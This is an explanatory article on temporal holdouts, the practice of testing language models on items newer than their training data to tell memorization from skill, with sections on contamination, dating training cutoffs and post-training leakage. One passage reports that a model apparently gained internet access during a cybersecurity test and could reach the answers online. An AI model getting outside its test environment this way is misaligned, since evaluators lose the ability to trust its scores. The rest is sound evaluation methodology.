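# Temporal holdouts: testing models on material newer than their training data to separate memorization from capability

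## What a test on newer material can and cannot separate

A temporal holdout is a set of test items that first became public after a language model's training data ended. If the dates are right, the items were not in the training data, so the model cannot have memorized their answers from it. Researchers use temporal holdouts to find out how much of a model's score on older public tests comes from memorizing those tests and how much reflects ability that carries over to new problems.

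### How test items get into training data

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (roughly a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers train one in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes this sequence and lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for a related model, Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

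A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many benchmarks are public so that anyone can rerun them, but this means their items may end up in the next model's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for exact text in web-scale collections, traces several ways this happens. Some benchmarks, such as the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, took their items from the web. Online quizzes and other benchmarks reuse items, as happened with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Papers and blogs quote single items as illustrations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, adds synthetic data built from benchmark problems and public datasets that still include their test portions.

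Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It happens to careful developers too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. In one post-training dataset, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error.

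### Between recall and skill

Memorization means that a model recalls an item or its answer from training instead of solving it. Contamination describes the data, so a contaminated model need not have memorized anything. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) uses "memorization" more narrowly, for a model's ability to reproduce training examples exactly or nearly so, but a model may recall an answer without being able to recite the question. Capability is the ability to solve items of a given kind that the model has not seen. A model that remembers an item might have been able to solve it anyway.

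Recall and skill shade into each other, and a date cuts the range at only one point.

| Step | What the model draws on | Its effect on newer items |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | The item itself and its answer | Disappears |
| Recall of a near copy | A reworded item, or the same item with other numbers | Disappears unless the new item resembles an older one |
| Task familiarity | Practice on the same type of task | Remains |
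| General skill | Methods that also work on other types of task | Remains |

Models can be very good at verbatim recall. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave four models the designs of 675 cancer trials, with titles and registry numbers removed, and asked which trials they were. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of them, and nobody can deduce that number from a trial's design. Fezzi also shows that dating trials by when their results appeared hides this recall. The model still named 66% of the newest group, whose results appeared from 2025 on. Those trials had reached their main completion date before the model's training data ended, so they were not new to the model.

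Near copies are harder to exclude. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) gives an example of the simplest kind, a problem in which "Alice has 8 pens" becomes "Alice has 5 pens". Spiesberger and colleagues searched for training examples that share a test problem's underlying logic but word it differently. They found at least one for 75.9% of the test problems they took from the programming-contest site Codeforces. A contest problem published after a model's training data was collected can closely match one that has been online for ten years, so the model may still be recalling the solution.

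Testing on newer material does not remove the effect of task familiarity, the skill gained from practice on a benchmark's type of task. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half used for training and to 87.3% on the other half. It stayed at about 28% on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, but the comparison is weak because that score is close to chance. The model would presumably have scored just as high on MuSR items written after its training.

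Results differed on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, where training on exact copies of half the items raised scores by 16.6 percentage points on that half and only 2.4 on the other. A test on newer items would have exposed most of that gain as memorization. How much training on some items improves scores on others evidently depends on the benchmark. Developers can also improve scores on unseen items by training on the same type of task, without using any test items. A good score on newer items therefore supports a claim about new items of that type, but a claim about general skill also needs a different kind of test.

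### Reading a fall from 80% to 60%

The comparison divides test items by the model's cutoff, the date its training data end. The stated cutoff is the date the developer gives, and the measured cutoff is the date at which the model's knowledge of dated facts or texts drops in tests. Older items became public before whichever cutoff is used, and newer items became public after it.

Suppose a model scores 80% on older items and 60% on newer ones. The post-cutoff drop, accuracy on older items minus accuracy on newer items, is 20 points. The basic inference is that the extra 20 points came from recall, because skill helps on both sets but recall of the items helps only on the older one.

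A drop in accuracy from older to newer items estimates how much recall inflated the older score, but it doesn't show how much the model memorized. Suppose the model can solve a share *s* of the items in either set without recall, and recalls a share *m* of the older items. If it is equally likely to recall items it can and can't solve, its accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* on older items and *s* on newer ones. With *s* = 0.6, a score of 0.8 on older items requires *m* = 0.5. The model has then memorized half the older set, but the drop is only 20 points because it could have solved many of those items anyway. Memorizing just 20% of the older items would produce the same drop if the model would otherwise have failed all of them. If it had memorized only items it could already solve, there would be no drop.

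Even that estimate assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Suppose the model has memorized nothing and solves 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. If three quarters of the older items are easy but only a quarter of the newer ones are, it scores 80% on the older set and 60% on the newer one, the same as in the first case. This is a real concern because contests, registries and websites change over the years. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that such shifts are certain in any natural dataset collected over time.

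Chance can also explain a lower score on newer items. A model whose true accuracy was still 80% would score 60% or less on ten newer items about one time in eight, but on a hundred newer items it would do so fewer than once in 100,000 tries. Real sets of newer items are often small. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) split 1,000 data-science programming tasks at June 2024, which left 904 older tasks and 96 newer ones. On average, pass rates were slightly lower on the newer tasks. GPT-5.4's fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. The typical chance error on 96 such tasks is about five points, so chance could explain either change. The split also used the same date for every model, but a test of recall needs to use each model's own training cutoff.

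Fezzi's test on cancer trials shows how hard it can be to separate the possible explanations for a drop in score. The task was to forecast whether a trial would run to completion or stop early. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the main set and 0.647 on 136 trials whose status became final after its cutoff. Fezzi says the drop could reflect "lost memory, or a harder set of trials", since the later trials differed in kind from the main set. Only 35 of the later trials had stopped early, so the 95% interval for their score is wide, from 0.546 to 0.743. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it could explain a good part of it.

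The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret. Easier newer items or the way the questions are written can cancel the effect of recall. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a model write reasoning questions from dated research papers and found no drop after the cutoff. Fill-in-the-blank questions on the abstracts of such papers mostly did show a drop. A flat result may mean only that the questions no longer resemble anything the model could recall.

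### Why researchers rely on dates

Outsiders mostly cannot search a model's training data for test items, which would be simpler than testing on newer material. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. For example, Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub and Hugging Face as sources, along with user data and synthetic data, but this is too little detail for anyone to check whether a particular test item was included.

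Access to the training data would not settle the matter either. The usual check is string matching, which looks for runs of words or characters shared by a training document and a test item. *K2-Horizon*, for instance, describes a search for any shared run of eight tokens. Rewording a test item breaks up these runs, so string matching can miss the copy. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the near copies they had found, the filters together removed 10.87% of those for Codeforces and 0.57% for MBPP. Labels have also failed to keep test items out of training data. The creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, put a marker string in every file so that developers could exclude the files, but Roberts and colleagues report that BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data.

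A test based on dates requires much less from the developer. Roberts and colleagues, who applied the method to Codeforces and the mathematics site Project Euler, call the training cutoff a natural experiment. It separates items the model has probably seen from those it probably has not, and anyone who can query the model can compare its results on the two groups. But the groups also differ in whatever else changed over those years.

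Newer items are also useful without older ones. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held on March 21–22, after almost all of the model's pretraining data had been collected. Its score of 79.5% is a cleaner estimate of capability than a score on an old contest would be, but without an older set for comparison, it does not measure how much recall inflates other scores. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) used a temporal holdout to check a gain from further pretraining on newer text. Five of six models also improved on questions about events later than the whole training collection, by amounts similar to their gains on the main test, so recall of the source articles could not explain the improvement.

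### The same problem in forecasting and finance

Forecasters faced this problem long before language models. A flexible enough formula will fit almost any past series, so they fit it on earlier years and score it on later ones, which is called an out-of-sample test. In finance, testing a forecasting or trading method on past data is called a backtest. If information from after the test date slips in, it inflates the results, which is called lookahead bias. A language model asked to forecast the markets of 2019 has this problem because its training data already covers them. Telling the model to ignore later information does not reliably help. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled economic figures even when told to respect an earlier cutoff. Some researchers therefore build point-in-time models, trained only on text written before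 a fixed date. Others use test dates after the model's training data ends. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) did this in astronomy with GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024. Later research answered 14.7% of one method's questions within four years for test dates before that cutoff, and 16.0% within only about two years for the 2024 test date, because the record stopped in June 2026. These results show no sign of recall, but with 50 questions per date, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

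### The order of work

The first step is to establish the model's training cutoff, because an error there misclassifies items as older or newer than the training data. The cutoff is rarely a single clear date. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, mentions datasets with varying cutoffs and some data collected as late as July 2026, the month of release. The second step is to collect the items and establish when each one, or its answer, became public. The third is to compare scores, then check whether difficulty, wording or chance could explain the difference. The last step is to correct for repeated tries, because someone who tests many models at many dividing dates will eventually find a large drop by luck.

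## Finding when a model's training data end

A tester who needs a cutoff usually has four dates to choose from: the stated cutoff, the date the model gives when asked, the measured cutoff and the release date. Depending on the model, these dates may fall within a few weeks or be years apart. When they are years apart, the choice determines which test items count as newer than the training data.

### What each date is good for

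A model's release date is a crude but hard-to-dispute limit on when its training data end. Nobody can train a model on text that does not exist yet, so items that appear after its release are new to it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) treats the release date as a hard upper bound only for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it without changing its name. Using the release date also excludes items published after the training data end but before the release, about two months' worth for Claude Fable 5.1 and ten months' worth for Gemini 3 Pro.

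A model's answer about its cutoff is the weakest evidence of when its training data end. A model has no record of its training, and its answer is generated text like any other. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, gave its cutoff as September 2021, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in one answer. That is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so the newer models may be repeating text written by or about it.

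The stated cutoff is the natural starting point because only the developer knows what went into the training data, but developers mean different things by it. A measured cutoff is the date at which the model's recall of dated material becomes weak. It doesn't require trusting the developer, and it may be the best evidence for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no public stated cutoff. However, recall usually becomes weak some time before the training data end.

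### How developers stated cutoffs in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists an exact day, April 30, 2026, as the "knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists both a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the last date for which the model has broad and dependable knowledge, and a "training data cutoff". Both are June 2026 for this model, which came out on September 1, but they can differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data at July 2025. A tester who used the first date would count five months of training material as new. This mistake is easy to make because, in October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* showed only one date per model and referred readers elsewhere for both cutoffs.

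In the model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gives March 2026 as the cutoff but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The later date is the one that matters for a temporal holdout, because nobody outside Google knows which domains got the newer data.

Since August 2, 2025, European law has required developers to publish a summary of the training data when they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Under the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary gives the latest month in which the developer collected training data, which is closer to what testers need. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2, 2026, and models already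 on the market before the requirement began have until August 2, 2027.

Not every developer states when it last collected training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, gives the knowledge cutoff, January 2025, as the latest date of collection, with a note that Google may update models after that date. Gemini 3 Pro reached the EU market in November 2025. These summaries can also change, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers who train a model further to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference.

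### Perplexity over dated text

Outsiders have been trying to measure cutoffs for several years. An early method, from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, uses perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | the tokens before it)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Text that appeared many times in the model's training data has a low perplexity.

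Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities, averaged the rest, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The model best matches the version of Wikipedia from the month with the lowest average. News articles do not change from month to month, so for the New York Times they used 500 different articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity began to climb.

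The method worked well on three models trained only on the Pile, a public text collection. Their perplexity was lowest for March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. But for RedPajamas, a family of open models, the best match was mid-2019, even though their training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

The training data were public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from versions older than 2023, and most of it had come through Common Crawl. Even the newest crawl adds a lot of old text, because it collects whatever is online at the time, including copies of Wikipedia pages that other sites made years earlier and never updated.

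Developers try to remove repeated documents, but their filters miss many of them. The web dataset RefinedWeb excluded every page on wikipedia.org, but still contained Wikipedia text copied from other sites. C4, another web dataset, kept two documents that differed only in their spacing. The training data may therefore contain dozens of copies of an old version of a page and only one of the current version, so the model predicts the old wording best. Removing duplicates can also move the measured date back. The Pile deliberately included its March 2020 Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia, one of the models trained on the Pile, was trained without the extra copies and best matched Wikipedia from an earlier date, because the old web copies were still in the data.

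This is a serious limitation for a temporal holdout. Measuring perplexity identifies the version of a text that dominates the training data, but the tester needs to know the latest version included. For RedPajamas, the two versions were almost four years apart. The method also requires the probability of every token, so it works mainly on open models.

### Change points in dated news questions

Pęzik and colleagues ask the model questions instead, so their benchmark works on any model that can answer. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have known before the news broke. One example is who was shot outside a New York hotel early on December 4, 2024. They rejected questions that could be answered in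 advance, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

Each model gets the questions with an instruction to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second model grades every answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agrees with the reference answer, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The grades, in date order, then go into an algorithm called PELT, which looks for change points, the dates at which the average grade shifts. It splits the series into segments so as to minimize

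(total misfit within the segments) + (penalty × number of change points).

Misfit is typically the squared distance of each grade from its segment's average. An extra change point always improves the fit a little, so the algorithm adds one only when the improvement exceeds the penalty. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the number of change points in advance. Refusals are counted separately because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about events after some date, even though its training data includes later text.

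| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Change points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

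Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic added a more limited set of later data. But in their results, at least eleven models from nine companies have a change point in the weeks of February 19 or 26, 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same two weeks. A change in the questions, or in web sources that all of them use, seems a more likely cause. The last change point is a better guide to the end of the training data, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it is within a month or so of the stated cutoff.

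The dates for gpt-oss-120b are much harder to reconcile. Its answers get worse in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff reported by Pęzik and colleagues and two years after the date in the model's own answer about its cutoff. The model was poor at news throughout, with an average grade of only 0.72 before the change point. A model that retains so little could easily show no trace of its last ten months of training data, particularly since the most recent events have the least coverage on the web when a developer collects the data.

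A model's training data can also extend past its stated cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a stated cutoff of September 2021, but its grades fall in two steps, the second in April 2022, so its training data apparently included some later text.

### Economic facts with a control for guessing

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement so far. Its benchmark, FinDendro, was built to check the safeguards people use in financial backtests. It has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly figures such as inflation and oil prices, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The correct answer is the figure as first published, before any revision. The model chooses among four values for a numerical fact, spaced about one typical monthly change apart, and among raised,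 lowered and unchanged for a rate decision.

Many of these questions are easy to answer without recall, because this month's figure is often close to last month's. Repeating the previous value would pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues leave those facts out of the knowledge score. Because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, the researchers average accuracy across the three kinds of decision, which gives a model that always answers "unchanged" a score of one third. Guessing would score about 27% on the 1,340 facts that remain.

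The measured cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold halfway between guessing and the model's own accuracy for 2015–2020:

threshold = 0.27 + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − 0.27).

A model with 77% accuracy in those years would have a threshold of 52%.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether models can distinguish recalling a value from guessing it. They repeated each question with every value listed twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess.

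| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Correct answers | Chose "I know" | Correct on facts where it chose "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | Third quarter of 2024 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | 43% | 48% | 29% |

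GPT-5's measured cutoff matches its stated one, but its "I do not know" answers are an unreliable guide to what it can recall. When it chose "I do not know" for facts from before its measured cutoff, it still got 75% of them right, compared with 33% for facts from after the cutoff. For example, it chose "I do not know" for Intel's closing price in January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51. The mismatch was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed knowledge for only 5%. A test limited to facts that GPT-5 says it does not know would therefore still include many that it can recall. The small Qwen3-8B model overstated its knowledge, choosing "I know" for 71% of the facts with an accuracy of 36%.

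Researchers who run backtests often tell the model to answer as of a past date. Qian and colleagues tested this by asking for predictions with and without an opening line such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023." With the date, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B stopped claiming prior knowledge altogether, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. The instruction changed how the models labeled their answers but didn't stop them from using what they remembered. When given the date, GPT-5 labeled 99% of its answers within its measured window as predictions and got 82% of those right. It got only 39% right on later facts, so the 82% greatly overstates its forecasting skill.

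FinDendro has weaknesses too. An accuracy of 39% after the cutoff is still above guessing, perhaps because a model can extrapolate a trend, and the control removes only the simplest kind of extrapolation. The measured cutoff also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from one half to one third of the distance moved the cutoffs of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most three months, but even lower thresholds gave unstable dates. The benchmark could be checked on point-in-time models, whose true cutoffs are known. However, those that Qian and colleagues tried were so small that they scored close to guessing both before and after their cutoffs, so the results don't show whether the benchmark dates cutoffs correctly.

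### Three boundaries for Llama 3.3 70B

Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, but FinDendro puts it in the middle of 2021. Pęzik and colleagues name October 2023 as the likely date, although the last change point in their results is in September. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked the model whether a share price rose or fell on a given day. They found that its readiness to answer collapsed right after December 2023, but they used yearly averages, which could not have shown a change within 2023.

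The probes disagree because they measure different things. FinDendro requires a model to pick the exact figure from close alternatives, which it can do reliably only if the figure appeared often in its training data. The news questions are about stories that an average of about ten outlets covered. The share-price probe counts any definite answer, right or wrong. FinDendro's results also hint that models keep giving definite answers after their accuracy drops. Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing "I know this value" until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen.

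These results show that recall of certain facts became unreliable, not that training stopped before December 2023. A model can fail all of these probes and still have seen a test item. For example, a programming problem may have been in code that the developer collected long after most of the news in the training data, or in the post-training data. In the clearest case, the perplexity method dates RedPajamas's knowledge of Wikipedia to 2019, although its developers certainly trained it on text from 2023.

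Qian and colleagues recommend running backtests only on periods after the measured boundary, with a margin for error. For Llama 3.3 70B, this would allow backtests on ten quarters that fall inside the training period according to Meta's date. They also warn against using FinDendro to certify that a model is free of leaks for a given period. For test items, this warning is better advice than the recommendation.

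Measured dates earlier than the official cutoff are common among newer models too. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) asked models 20 times for the market's direction in each month, and used the last month for which more than a tenth of the replies named a direction as the measured date. Seven of the models had an official cutoff. The measured date was three to eight months before it for five of them, the same for Llama 3.1 70B, and one month after it for GPT-5.4 mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured date was four months before the reliable cutoff and nine months before the end of the training data.

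### What a wrong date does to the result

The effect of a wrong date is easy to work out. Suppose a model would score *s* without recall, and that having seen an item adds *g* points on average. If it saw a share *a* of the older items and a share *b* of the newer ones, it scores *s* + *ga* on the older set and *s* + *gb* on the newer set. The post-cutoff drop is then

drop = *g* × (*a* − *b*).

If memorization adds 20 points on items the model has seen, and the model saw 90% of the older items and 30% of the newer ones, its score drops by 20 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 12 points from the older items to the newer ones. With the right cutoff date, the model would have seen none of the newer items and the drop would be 18 points, so the tester underestimates the drop by a third. The score on the newer items is also too high, since a model that would get 60% without memorization gets 66% on the supposedly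 unseen items.

A cutoff set only four months too early can mean that the model has seen 30% of the newer items. Suppose those items are spread evenly over the year after the tester's cutoff, and training took in 90% of the items from the first four months. The share seen is then 0.9 × 4/12, or 30%. A cutoff eight months too early, at the upper end of Jia's range, raises the share to 60% and shrinks the drop to 6 points. With FinDendro's date for Llama 3.3 70B, a newer set from the following twelve months would lie entirely within the stated training period. The model could have seen as much of it as of the older set, in which case the drop would be zero however much the model had memorized.

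A cutoff that is too late does less harm. It puts some unseen items in the older set, which lowers *a*. If *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is again 12 points. But none of the newer items were in the training data, so the newer score is still 60%, not inflated by memorization.

### Choosing a date and a safety margin

Because the two errors have such different consequences, it makes sense to use separate dates for the two sets and leave a gap between them.

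The newer items should date from after the release of the exact version under test, if there are enough of them. If not, the tester can use the latest of three dates: the training-data cutoff (not the reliable-knowledge cutoff), the last month of data collection in the public summary, and the last measured change point. The tester may move this date later because of a measurement, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but should never move it earlier. Where the developer publishes only a general "knowledge cutoff", six months is a sensible minimum margin, because Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ran five months past its reliable-knowledge cutoff. Google's two dates for Gemini 3.7 Flash are fourteen months apart, so six months would be too little if a developer published only the earlier of two such dates. Jia adds that several 2026 models come with web search or other tools switched on, and that the tester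 has to turn these off because a model that can search can find material newer than its training data.

The set of older items should end before the measured cutoff, where the training data are likely to be dense. Measured dates are uncertain, so it is worth ending the set a few months earlier still. In Jia's checks, changing the threshold moved most measured dates by no more than a month, but it moved one by nine months.

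For Llama 3.3 70B, the newer set would start after December 6, 2024, the day Meta released the weights. The older set would end in early 2023 based on the news questions, or in mid-2021 based on FinDendro. The items in between belong in neither set, though the tester can report them separately. The kind and difficulty of new items can change a good deal over a gap of two or three years. A tester who can't accept that can shorten the gap by ending the older set later, since an item wrongly placed in that set only makes the drop in score look smaller.

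## Training that continues after the cutoff

Even when a tester knows exactly when pretraining ended, the model may have seen newer test items, because training continues after that date, sometimes on material only weeks old. A model with web search can also look up items during the test. Later training can give the model practice on a benchmark's type of task, which raises its score on both older and newer items.

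### How newer items reach the model

| Route | What it can bring in | Does a stated cutoff usually cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on newer text | Test items and pages that discuss them | Yes, if the developer updates the date |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | Recent questions with answers; practice on the task | Often not |
| Reinforcement learning | Recent problems with checkable answers; practice on the task | Often not |
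| Training on user data | Items that testers sent to the model | Often not |
| Unannounced updates to a served model | Any of the above, after release | No |
| Web search during the test | The item, its answer or a discussion of it | No |

If a developer doesn't say which training stages its stated cutoff covers, the safest assumption is that the cutoff marks the end of the pretraining text, including any continued pretraining. For later stages, the latest month of data collection given in the developer's public summary is a better guide.

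In supervised fine-tuning, another model may write the example answers, which then contain some of that model's knowledge. A model whose pretraining text ends in 2024 could learn about a 2026 contest this way.

Reinforcement learning needs even less material, only problems and an answer key, so a mathematics contest becomes usable for training as soon as both are online. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

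Testers can also leak their own test items by sending them to a model whose developer trains on user data. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, suspect that this happened with FOMC, a dataset about Federal Reserve communications. Later GPT-3 models did notably well on FOMC, even though it was released after their training data ended. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and OpenAI may have used what they sent to update the models, though there is no direct evidence of this.

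A model can also find answers through search, without any training. In August 2026, Chivers reported in the news outlet Semafor that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had gained internet access during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online.

Later training on newer items can completely hide memorization. In the previous section's example, having seen an item added 20 points, so a model that had seen 90% of the older items and none of the newer ones scored 18 points lower on the newer set. If post-training included half of the newer items, the drop would be only 20 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 8 points. If the developer favored recent problems, so that the model had seen 30% of the older items and 60% of the newer ones, it would score 6 points higher on the newer set, and the tester would find no sign of memorization.

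### Whether detectors notice

Several groups have deliberately contaminated models during post-training to test whether existing detectors would detect it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Fine-tuning on clean data raised its average accuracy on six mathematics and science benchmarks by about 11 points, to 38.4%. When they added half of each benchmark's items to the training data, with worked answers from a stronger model, accuracy reached 47.2%.

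They then ran ten published detectors, many of which rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a seen item above an unseen one, so guessing would score 50%. Three simple detectors averaged about 73%. A fourth, which requires access to data resembling the training data, reached 89%.

A short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems lowered the scores of all ten detectors. The contaminated model's accuracy was still 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same steps without any test items, so about five of the original nine points of inflation remained. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about six of seven points remained.

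Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to seen and unseen items move closer together during reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a correction used in many reinforcement learning algorithms, which reweights each attempt by how much its probability has changed and limits the size of the update. A simpler algorithm without the correction left the two groups distinguishable, and adding the correction made them harder to tell apart.

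Detection was even worse when they fine-tuned reasoning models on test items as the last step of training. The models' test scores rose a great deal, but almost all the detectors performed close to guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar items they had not seen, which removed the contrast between seen and unseen items that the detectors rely on.

Using test items only in reinforcement learning had little effect on accuracy in these experiments, which was 39.7% with the items and 40.5% without them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the runs were much shorter than those used to train leading open reasoning models.

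Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, studied this kind of contamination in isolation. They mixed half the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, into a large set of training problems. The 2025 contest took place after the models' pretraining cutoff, so a tester relying on that date would have counted all its problems as newer than the training data, including the half used in training.

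Existing detectors again did little better than guessing. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning directly raise the probability of particular texts, but reinforcement learning rewards whichever attempt reaches the right answer. Tao and colleagues therefore looked for a different trace, the tendency of a model to settle on one line of reasoning for problems that earned it rewards. Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

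1. The model solves the problem, and the tester records its uncertainty at each token.
2. The model sees its own solution and has to produce a different one.
3. The tester compares the two records of uncertainty. If they are very similar, the model has probably stayed on a path it learned in training.

The uncertainty at each token is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each possible next token. It is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 1. The method improved on existing detectors by up to 30% on the same kind of ranking measure, but it requires token probabilities, which may not be available from a closed model.

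*LaRA* (2026) looks for contamination in a model's internal layers instead, so it requires the weights. Its test for each model used 30 problems from the model's own reinforcement learning data and 30 unseen problems from AIME 2026. The two sets also differ in source and date, so a detector could tell them apart without detecting whether the model trained on them. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 50 papers on detection and warns that detectors easily fail when seen and unseen texts differ in kind. It also reports that several methods did no better than guessing on pretraining data. A detector's failure to find contamination is therefore weak evidence that post-training left the newer items out.

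### Practice without the test items

Practice on a benchmark's type of task can begin during pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation task during training. Examples include adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data and rewriting ordinary text as questions and answers. Developers also do it indirectly when they choose the pretraining data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores, as the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 did.

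To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models (models without a separate fine-tuning stage) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models have often had more computation, so the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

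Here *r* is the accuracy of guessing, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, and *c* is the point where models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

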